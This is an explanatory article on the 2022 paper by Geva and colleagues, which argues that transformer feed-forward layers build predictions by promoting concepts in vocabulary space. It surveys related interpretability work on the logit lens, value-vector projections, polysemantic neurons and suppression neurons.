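# Feed-forward layers promote concepts in vocabulary space: the 2022 paper by Geva, Caciularu, Wang and Goldberg

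## How can a feed-forward layer's output be read as words?

A feed-forward layer is one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, the researchers Mor Geva, Avi Caciularu, Kevin Ro Wang and Yoav Goldberg proposed an account of how these layers help a model predict the next word. On their account, each layer adds many small vectors to the model's running state, and many of those vectors correspond to a concept that people can recognise. The prediction forms mainly because these additions raise the scores of some words rather than rule out others. The paper appeared in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

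The paper's analysis depends on translating a vector inside the network into a list of words. The method uses a short piece of algebra to combine two ideas from 2020, the "logit lens" and the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 used in much of this work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the token representation or the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes it as a shared state to which every layer adds its output.

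Layers come in pairs, one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the representation by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each layer adds its output to the representation instead of replacing it, so the vector at the top of the stack is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added.

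To get a prediction, the model multiplies that last vector x by the output matrix E. The matrix has one row e_w for each token w, and the dot product e_w · x is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(e_w · x) / Σ_u exp(e_u · x)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so a token's probability depends on every other token's logit as well as its own.

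### The logit lens

The token representation has the same length at every depth, so an intermediate one can be multiplied by E. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, and named the method the logit lens.

The test text was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and the post shows the highest-scoring token at each position for every second layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers ranked "oreceptor" first before later ones ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at some layers and then a comma, but the correct token was "billion". The top tokens were usually nonsense in the very early layers, then tokens of the right part of speech or register, and then good guesses, though some texts skipped a stage. By the middle of the network,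 the model's final top token was in most cases already ranked near the top. After a single layer, the input token had already faded, and the readout was closer to the final output than to the input.

Good guesses sometimes form late. When the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" appeared as a guess only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from the first half of the text.

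According to nostalgebraist, there are two reasons why a matrix built for the last layer might also decode the output of the twentieth. Each layer computes x + f(x), so leaving x unchanged is easy to learn, and there is little reason for a layer to switch to a different basis (set of coordinates). Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes across the layers rather than one big one. These reasons make a shared basis plausible but don't guarantee it. In principle, every layer of a network could first rotate the previous layer's vector arbitrarily and correct for the rotation afterwards. Such a network could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, but the logit lens would produce gibberish from it.

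So researchers need to check, for each model, whether a given layer shares the output's basis. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens's failure at middle layers well documented. The method is still in ordinary use. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for people outside the field, presents it with much the same warning nostalgebraist originally gave, that the lens picks up some of the information present at a layer, but not necessarily the information the model goes on to use.

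### Keys and values

The logit lens reads a running total, so it doesn't show what a single layer added or which of that layer's parameters were responsible. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) provided a way to study these contributions in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, although most research had focused on attention. They proposed treating the two feed-forward matrices as a pair of matching lists.

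Entry i in the first list is a key vector k_i, and entry i in the second is a value vector v_i. The layer takes the dot product of its input x with every key, and a non-linear function f turns each result into a coefficient, m_i = f(x · k_i). The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Each key and its value make up one neuron. This is almost the same as an older design called a neural memory, in which a softmax over the keys sets how much of each stored value to return. In a feed-forward layer, the coefficients do not have to add up to one, and hundreds of pairs can be active together.

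The hypothesis was that a key responds to some pattern in the preceding text and that its value scores the tokens likely to follow. The test used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer and 65,536 in all.

The researchers first sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in total. For each key, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the prefixes. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". A key in layer 16 responded to sentences that were about television shows but had no wording in common. Surface patterns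 dominated layers 1 to 9, while topics or relations dominated the layers above. An automated check on 1,600 keys supported this, as deleting the last word of a matching prefix changed the coefficient less in the upper layers.

Finding a pattern for every key is striking, but a pattern had to appear in only three of a key's 25 prefixes to count, and a single person labelled each key. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much lower figure for a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. One author looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random neurons from a middle layer, and saw no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons. Part of the difference must come from a stricter standard, since the same annotator also rejected 35 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained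 to produce readable features. Still, the Wikipedia model's perfect score looks more like an upper bound than a typical result for transformers.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output matrix, which in effect applies the logit lens to a parameter instead of a running state. They then compared the highest-scoring token with the token that came next in the corresponding key's best-matching training example. In one case where the two tokens matched, a key in layer 15 responds to "But when bees and wasps resemble", and its value vector gives "each" the highest score.

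Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose from layer 11 to a maximum of only 3.5% of values. Random guessing from this model's vocabulary of about 268,000 words would agree 0.0004% of the time, so there is a real signal in the upper layers. The test is strict because it requires an exact match between one token and one example. When the authors took the 100 values with the most sharply peaked scores (97 of them from layers 11 to 16) and allowed a match with any of the key's top 50 examples, 46 passed. They called it naïve to assume that all layers work in the same space, and suggested that the lower layers may not.

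The last experiment tested how the pairs combine. On 4,000 sentence prefixes from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs were active at a time. At every layer, the top token of the summed output matched no single value vector's top token in at least about 68% of cases. The exceptions were often easy cases, since in 60% of them the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the input was shorter than five tokens. A layer's output is therefore usually a blend, and looking for a single pair that supplied the top token will usually fail.

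### Splitting one update into thousands

If the winner of the sum is the favourite of none of its parts, what does each part do to the prediction? This is where the 2022 paper begins. Let x be the representation that enters a feed-forward layer. In key-value form the layer's output is

FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

and the model adds this output to x. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues call each term m_i v_i a sub-update. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 value vectors each, which makes 36,864 sub-updates for every token that passes through, most of them with small coefficients.

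Multiplying by the output matrix is a linear operation, so it can go inside the sum. After the layer has acted, the logit of token w is

e_w · (x + FFN(x)) = e_w · x + Σ_i m_i (e_w · v_i)

Each sub-update adds m_i (e_w · v_i) to the logit of w. The static score e_w · v_i depends only on parameters, which are fixed after training, so anyone with a copy of the model can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. Sorting the tokens by this score gives the value vector's vocabulary projection, the ranked list of words the paper uses to interpret it. The coefficient m_i depends on the text but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. The text therefore determines how strongly the value vector contributes, but doesn't change the order of the words on the list as long as the coefficient is positive.

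In the 2022 paper's two models, the coefficient is never strongly negative. The Wikipedia model's non-linear function, ReLU, sets every negative match to zero, and GPT-2's function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17. Many of today's models instead use a gated design called SwiGLU, as Zhang and colleagues note, in which the coefficient is the product of two separate matches with the input. Ye and colleagues write out the same sum for such layers, so the decomposition still holds and only the formula for m_i changes. However, a gated coefficient can be strongly negative. The value vector then lowers the scores of the words at the top of its list, and someone who reads the list without checking the sign will think the vector promotes those words.

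The formula leaves out bias terms, which are constants that some models add at each step, and layer normalisation, a rescaling that complicates the sum. It also covers only the direct route from a sub-update to the logits. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in models, states the additivity as a theorem over all layers, in which a neuron's contribution to the final logit of w is its coefficient times v · e_w, whatever the other neurons contribute. The theorem takes the coefficients as given, but a sub-update in layer 3 also changes the input to every layer above it, and with it the coefficients there. A vocabulary projection doesn't show this indirect effect. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) use the name "query neurons" for neurons that matter because they activate others, and that may carry no information about the predicted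 token themselves.

### From scores to probabilities

Logits add up neatly and probabilities do not. Write s_w for the amount that a sub-update adds to the logit of w. Putting the new logits into the softmax and dividing top and bottom by the old denominator gives the exact effect:

p′(w) = p(w) exp(s_w) / Σ_u p(u) exp(s_u)

Here p is the distribution one would read off before the sub-update and p′ the one after it. Token w gains probability only if exp(s_w) is larger than the denominator, that is, if

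s_w > log Σ_u p(u) exp(s_u)

The right-hand side is a kind of average of all the added scores, weighted toward tokens that are already probable. A token's added score has to exceed that average, not just zero.

The 2022 paper gives a simpler rule, that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative one decreases it, but this rule is too strong. The paper correctly derives that the new probability is proportional to exp(e_w · x) · exp(s_w), and it describes the softmax denominator as constant. The denominator is the same for every token, but the sub-update changes it, so the sign of a token's score doesn't by itself determine whether the token's probability goes up or down.

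To illustrate the difference, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, one value vector has the static scores below, and its coefficient for the current text is 2.

| Token | Logit before | Static score | Score added | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 55% | 49% |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 33% | 45% |
| tea | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 12% | 6% |

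All three scores are positive, but two of the three tokens become less likely. A token's probability rises only if its score is above a threshold that depends on all the tokens' scores. Here the threshold is about 0.90, and the score for "dog" is above it while the score for "cat" is just below. A token with a negative score can therefore become more likely if the other tokens' scores are even lower. "Cat" starts 0.5 ahead of "dog", and each unit of the coefficient narrows that gap by 0.2, so "dog" becomes more likely than "cat" once the coefficient exceeds 2.5.

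Yu (2023) objected in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2022 paper did not account for the other tokens. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, changes no probability. In an example from Yu and Ananiadou, four tokens have logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits gives the same distribution as adding 6, 4, 4 and 4. In both cases, the last three tokens become less likely even though their logits increase.

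The starting logits also matter in practice. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied a vector trained with reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model adds this vector to its last layer at every position, and the vector's direction is closest to that of the token "To". Across 1,000 prompts, adding it raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, but mainly at the first position of the answer, even though the addition was the same everywhere.

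The paper's way of reading value vectors still works after this correction, because the denominator cancels when two tokens are compared. The ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exactly exp(s_w − s_u), so the sub-update in the example multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by about 1.5, whatever else is in the vocabulary. The token with the highest added score always gains probability, unless all the scores are equal. When the coefficient is positive, that token is the one at the top of the vector's list. For any other token, a positive score alone is much weaker evidence that the layer has promoted it.

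## Does each value vector stand for a concept people can recognise?

A value vector's ranked list of tokens is useful only if the tokens at the top have something in common. Geva and colleagues tested this by having people read the lists. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of their two models and took the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. This gave 160 lists from WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model, and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2.

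### The annotation experiment

Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens in each list. They described each pattern and labelled it as semantic (mammals, for example) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). For WikiLM they used a third label, names, because names make up a large part of its vocabulary. That vocabulary also has many rare words, so the researchers gave the students a short description of each token from the WordNet dictionary or Wikipedia. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average.

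The paper prints one completed sheet, for a vector in layer 6 of WikiLM:

| Pattern | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Positions and directions (semantic) | front, ahead, forward, before, rear, fore, aft, upstream, posterior, north, east, northbound and 12 others |
| Naming (semantic) | Name, name, surname |
| None | hind, Etymology, chin |

This vector clearly has a theme, but the labelling was rough. "Naming" covers only three tokens, although the students were supposed to ignore any pattern with fewer than four. "Hind" belongs with "rear" and "aft" but has no label, and the description beside it was of a spotted fish.

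For comparison, the students annotated ten random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and ten complete feed-forward outputs per layer. The table gives the share of top-30 tokens that fitted some pattern.

| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs, without stopwords | 19.7% | 11.8% |
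| Whole layer outputs, with stopwords | 39.4% | 46% |

The share of value vectors' top-scoring tokens that fit a recognisable concept ranged across layers from 40% to 70% in WikiLM and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. One GPT-2 vector promotes units of measurement, and another promotes food and drink. In the 2020 test, by contrast, value vectors in the lower ten layers almost never predicted the next token. Geva and colleagues concluded that the vectors represent general concepts rather than specific next tokens.

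The paper uses its figures for a layer's whole output, which is what the model adds to the representation, to argue for splitting that output into sub-updates. At least half of the matching tokens in the whole outputs were stopwords (very common words such as "the") or punctuation. Without them, the share of matching tokens is lower than for random vectors. So the concepts that show up in single value vectors are mostly hidden once the layer adds the vectors together. This fits the earlier finding that the top token of the sum is usually not the top token of any single sub-update.

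The comparison depends on treating a list of stopwords as uninformative. If stopwords count, GPT-2's whole outputs score higher than its value vectors. Stopwords also take up places in the top 30 that other words could have filled. But even among the remaining places, only about 18% of GPT-2's tokens and 25% of WikiLM's fitted a pattern, at most half the value vectors' share.

### How strong is the evidence?

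Value vectors scored more than twice as high as random vectors in both models, so their lists aren't just noise. In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so the random vectors' entire 22.7% came from names. In GPT-2, they labelled 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens as semantic, against 4% for random vectors. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 12% for syntactic patterns in both groups. GPT-2's value vectors therefore beat random vectors only on semantic patterns, and a syntactic pattern in one of their lists is weak evidence that the vector encodes anything.

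Random vectors probably score above zero because words with similar uses tend to have similar rows in the output matrix, so a direction that happens to rank one surname highly will rank others highly too. People are also good at finding four related items among 30.

The results don't support the claim that *each* value vector stands for a concept. In GPT-2, 63% of the top tokens fitted no pattern, so an average list has 11 tokens with a pattern and 19 without. The average was 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, but a list needed only four related tokens out of 30 to count as having a concept. The sample covered about one in 300 value vectors in GPT-2 and one in 400 in WikiLM. The paper doesn't report the level of agreement between annotators or whether they knew which lists were random. With a threshold of only four tokens, a more generous annotator could have produced noticeably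 different totals.

Geva and colleagues reply that the figures underestimate how common concepts are because the task is hard. The annotators saw tokens without context, and many of the tokens were rare words, fragments of words or words with several meanings. Some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", require specialist knowledge. The missed "hind" is an example of this undercounting. However, better-informed annotators might also find more patterns in random lists, so the gap between real and random vectors is more informative than either figure alone.

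The plain projection leaves out the layer normalisation that GPT-2 applies to its representations, but this is a minor problem. When the researchers normalised the value vectors before projecting them, the top-30 lists still overlapped with the originals by 64.5% on average, compared with about zero for random vectors.

### Several concepts in one vector

The unmatched tokens could also mean that a value vector carries several concepts and that its list mixes them together. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gives the example of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. On technical text about negative and positive quantities, the neuron has a positive coefficient, and its value vector promotes "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets from computer code. The coefficient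 is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", which flips the vector's sign so that it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

Some vectors stand for a recognisable concept much more clearly than others. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located "concept vectors" for hundreds of concepts in two open models. Deleting these vectors removed the associated knowledge, so they affect what the model can say as well as having readable token lists. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. These results show that the 2022 interpretation can be right, but a few hundred selected vectors are weak evidence about a typical neuron.

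Avrahamy and colleagues used the concept vectors to look for a numerical sign that a vector carries a single concept. Their candidate was kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. If z is a token's score in the vector's vocabulary projection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, then

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. A high value means that the vector gives a few tokens extreme scores and has little effect on the rest. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Concept vectors already have unusually clean word lists, so the test shows only that kurtosis can pick out such lists. Training raises kurtosis. In a later OLMo model, it was near zero at the start, rose sharply early in training, and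 was highest in the middle and final layers.

The researchers' method, ROTATE, uses this signal to split a neuron's weight vector w into parts. It needs no text, only the weights. It starts by looking for a rotated copy v of w, with the same length but a different direction, that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(E v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The second penalises moving away from w, because otherwise the search could settle on a direction that has a clean word list but is unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting v a vocabulary channel.

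A second search would usually find the same channel, so the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores to exclude them from the kurtosis, then restarts from the original w. It repeats this 50 times for each vector. In a check on Gemma-2-2B, 20 rounds accounted for 78% of the vector's length with masking and 19% without it.

To test the channels, the researchers took 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the texts that matched it best, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting sentences. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, depending on the layer. The comparison method took the sparse autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights,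 and 33% to 49% of those passed. Random descriptions passed 17% to 25% of the time. The autoencoders were at some disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the token representation, not to split up weights.

A simpler method did much worse. It takes the top 50 tokens of the raw projection as the first concept, masks them, takes the next 50, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of the resulting descriptions were faithful. In a second test, a language model was asked which of five descriptions matched an activating text. It picked the simpler method's description 4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so it usually chose a description from an unrelated neuron. It picked ROTATE's description 49% to 60% of the time across the four layers. Reading further down the raw list therefore does not recover a neuron's other concepts.

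These tests used a vector on the neuron's input side, which helps decide when the neuron is active, so they don't directly test value vectors. To test those, the researchers inserted the value vector into a prompt in place of a token and recorded the words the model produced. Removing one channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's own top tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised that frequency by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. This suggests that the channels are largely separate. But the test is far from how the neuron normally works, because it multiplies the vector by up to 400 to match the size of a normal token embedding and inserts it at the start of the network.

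The researchers also deleted channels on the input side. Removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activity on that text close to zero, while removing other channels changed little. This result follows partly from the set-up, because they chose the channel for its large dot product with that input.

The most awkward result for the original method is that the channels' top tokens rarely rank high in the raw projection. For 20 input-side vectors in Gemma, 97.1% of these tokens ranked outside the projection's top 200. The median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000, close to the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds concepts that the raw projection misses. If the same is true of value vectors, a channel's top tokens can include ones that the neuron as a whole barely promotes. The logit formula uses the whole value vector, so a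 token halfway down that vector's ranking gets only a typical score, however high it ranks in one channel.

### One concept across several vectors

Splitting vectors more finely doesn't help if a concept is represented by a group of neurons together. The 2022 paper noted in its limitations that combinations of value vectors may produce new meanings. It started with single vectors because the number of possible combinations is enormous and because whole-layer sums were harder to read than their parts. But a whole-layer sum mixes everything that is active at once, so a small group of neurons that tend to be active together might still be readable.

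Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such groups. They recorded the coefficients of a layer's neurons over many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z represents a group of neurons, with a weight for each neuron, and the method keeps only the largest weights. The entries of Y are never negative and measure how strongly each group contributes at each token. The weighted sum of a group's value vectors is the single direction that the group adds to the representation.

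In GPT-2, the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week all shared a core set, and each day also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified these sets separately after the prompt "I think that". Amplifying the core set raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered those of most other days. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised the logit of "Tuesday" by only 0.5, but lowered those of all the other days by at least 2.2. In these cases, one set of neurons promotes days in general and another separates one day from the rest, so the specific word depends on both.

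Shafran and colleagues also compared their groups with sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The groups detected concepts in text about as well as the features did, and were better at pushing the model's output toward a concept. The study covered at most 400 groups per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons, and used a language model to score the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists related findings, including small sets of neurons that carry out rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting the range a number falls in.

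One neuron can belong to several groups, so these results are compatible with ROTATE's. A value vector may carry parts of several concepts, and it may take several vectors to represent one concept. Either would leave unrelated words in a top-30 list.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying sparse autoencoders mainly because of polysemantic neurons. Recent comparisons support that move less than one might expect. Ye and colleagues' annotator found clear patterns for few neurons and few autoencoder features. The team also ran both through an automated benchmark. In one of its tests, a language model summarises the texts that activate a neuron or feature, then predicts from the summary which new texts will activate it. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78. Keeping only the ten most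 active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77.

But a transformer with random, untrained weights scored 0.68 on the same test. This baseline serves the same purpose as the random vectors in the 2022 paper, and ordinary neurons scored only 0.03 higher. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was wider, with 0.75 for neurons and 0.66 for the baseline. Being "nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoders" is therefore a modest achievement, because much of both scores doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. The autoencoders were better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although the authors warn that those scores are unstable. The neurons were less likely to split one simple concept across several features.

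Experiments that change neurons are a better argument for splitting the output into neurons than the 2022 word lists, since they don't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that makes Llama-3.1-8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They set every other neuron to its average activity and checked whether the model still preferred the right form. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, similar to the number of autoencoder features needed. When they used the individual numbers in the layers' outputs instead of neurons, the sets had to be about 100 times larger.

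Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time. Across 13 transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. Ye and colleagues had found close matches for only 3.2% of a transcoder's features. They studied a middle layer, used a stricter threshold, and counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active.

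Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron has one meaning only up to a point. Neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most, but their consistency fell noticeably when weaker activations were included, while that of the transcoder features fell much less. Neurons also missed fine detail. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching neuron or feature and checked whether the phrase activated it more than anything else did. The phrase did so for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, a newer design with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

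The benchmark scores, the verb experiment and the consistency tests depend on when neurons are active or what happens when researchers change them. They support using the neuron as a unit of analysis, but they don't test whether the top tokens of its value vector describe what it does. A neuron can pass all of these tests and still have top tokens that people can't interpret, for instance if it acts mainly through later layers rather than directly on the logits.

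## Do feed-forward layers raise the right tokens or rule out the wrong ones?

A feed-forward layer can change the top token by raising the score of a new one or by lowering the score of the old one. In their 2020 paper on key-value memories, Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer "vetoes" the top token, so that one of the runners-up takes its place. They compared the top token before and after each feed-forward layer of the Wikipedia model. It usually stayed the same, even though the layer's own output tended to rank a different token first. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the token that the layer's output ranked first, and was usually a third token, which they called a "compromise". In the last layer, for example, "people" gave way to "same" and "gastric" to "stomach".

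A compromise can also happen when the layer lowers no token's logit. Suppose the logits so far are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "tea", and the layer adds 0, 3 and 4. "Dog" wins with 7, although it ranked second both in the logits so far and in the layer's update. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at the scores that the sub-updates give to the tokens that rise and fall.

### Saturation and elimination events

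The 2022 paper did this with 2,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, on WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer, Geva and colleagues took the ten sub-updates with the largest |m_i| · ‖v_i‖, the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. They recorded the scores these "dominant" sub-updates gave to one token in two kinds of event:

- In a saturation event, the layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays. The recorded token is the one that rises. There were 1,579 such events in GPT-2 and 1,184 in WikiLM, not counting the last layer.
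- In an elimination event, the leading token falls behind others. For each example, the researchers used the layer where the leader fell furthest, and recorded the token that fell. This gave 1,996 events in GPT-2 and 1,909 in WikiLM.

The table shows the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores, averaged over events.

| | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
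| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Geva and colleagues concluded that a token usually loses the top rank because other tokens are promoted above it. The rising tokens get a large positive score from at least one sub-update, while the falling tokens' positive and negative scores roughly cancel. If the layers worked by ruling tokens out, the falling tokens should have clearly negative scores. The evidence is better for GPT-2 than for WikiLM, where even the rising tokens had a mean score close to zero.

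The pattern breaks down near the top of both models, in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of WikiLM, where some dominant sub-updates gave the leading token strongly negative scores. The researchers grouped all value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction and traced the extreme scores to a few clusters, which contained 1.7% of the value vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. Some of these vectors promote very common tokens and occur at all depths, while others promote rare tokens and occur in the upper layers. Both kinds were active mainly on easy predictions, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, or on inputs of three tokens or fewer. The researchers suggested that the rare-token vectors pass along a finished prediction without changing its top tokens.

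The exception covers the layers where about half of GPT-2's predictions become final. In a larger sample of 10,000 examples, the final token became the top candidate and stayed there from layer 23 in 15% of cases and from layer 24 in another 34%. The saturation test leaves out layer 24.

### Problems with the test

The ten dominant sub-updates in a layer typically account for about 5% of the summed magnitude of all 4,096, and for more than 10% in some layers. That is a large share for 0.24% of the value vectors, but the other 4,086 sub-updates can still outweigh them. In GPT-2's saturation events, the ten dominant sub-updates had a mean score of 1.3, so together they added about 13 to the rising token's score. Ten random sub-updates had a mean of 0.01. If that is typical of the other 4,086, those added roughly 40 in total. For elimination events, the paper gives the random mean only as "below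 0.01", which is too coarse to show whether the smaller sub-updates together raised or lowered the falling token's score.

The sign of a score is also unreliable evidence, for a reason the 2022 paper doesn't discuss. It follows from the softmax alone. Take any model and add the same vector c to every row of its output matrix. The logit of token w becomes

(e_w + c) · x = e_w · x + c · x

The extra term is the same for every token, so all the probabilities stay exactly as they were, whatever the input. But the score that a sub-update gives to w changes from m_i (e_w · v_i) to

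m_i (e_w · v_i) + m_i (c · v_i)

and the second term can be positive or negative, depending on c. Suppose a sub-update gives 4 to the old leader and 9 to its rival, which looks like promotion. If c lowers every score from this sub-update by 6, the scores become −2 and 3, and the same sub-update now looks like a veto. The two models make identical predictions. (GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, so for this argument one would change only the output copy.)

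The difference of 5 between the two tokens is the same in both models, so differences between tokens within one sub-update are reliable evidence. The 2022 table doesn't report any such differences, because it gives the falling token's scores but not those of the token that overtook it. Even if it gave both, we would already know that the layer as a whole favoured the second token, since that token could not have overtaken the first otherwise.

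A better test would compare a token's score with the average over the whole vocabulary. A sub-update promotes a concept if it scores a few tokens far above that average, and suppresses one if it scores a few tokens far below it.

### Neurons that suppress tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a measure of this kind. They looked only at the shape of each value vector's scores across the vocabulary, without training new concept labels. High kurtosis means that a few tokens have extreme scores, and the skew then shows whether those scores lie mostly above the average (a "prediction neuron") or below it (a "suppression neuron"). Adding the same number to every score changes neither the kurtosis nor the skew.

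Gurnee and colleagues applied this to five versions of the 24-layer GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network, then the balance shifted suddenly to suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. The researchers therefore amended the 2022 claim, concluding that late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts.

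The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token did belong to the set they suppress, for example when the text continued with a year such as "1970", so they don't simply rule out wrong answers. The proposed explanation is that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. Since many prediction neurons promote the same tokens, the two groups together may give a better-calibrated estimate than either would alone.

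In gated models, one neuron can both promote and suppress the same tokens, depending on the sign of its coefficient. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes such a neuron in OLMo-7B. After the text "puts you on multiple webpages at", its coefficient is strongly negative and the neuron promotes "when". If the representation contains neither "when" nor other time-related words, the coefficient is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

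Gerstner and Schütze's main experiment compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it adds. In all 12 models they studied, the two tended to agree in the early and middle layers, which they call enrichment, and to oppose each other in the last layers, which they call depletion. Depletion is different from suppressing tokens, because a depletion neuron can promote a token. One of their examples detects that "these" is missing from the representation while words like "nowadays" are present, and then promotes "these". They also point out that depletion neurons in GPT-2 occur mostly in the earlier layers, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to where they occur in newer models.

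### Neurons that change the model's confidence

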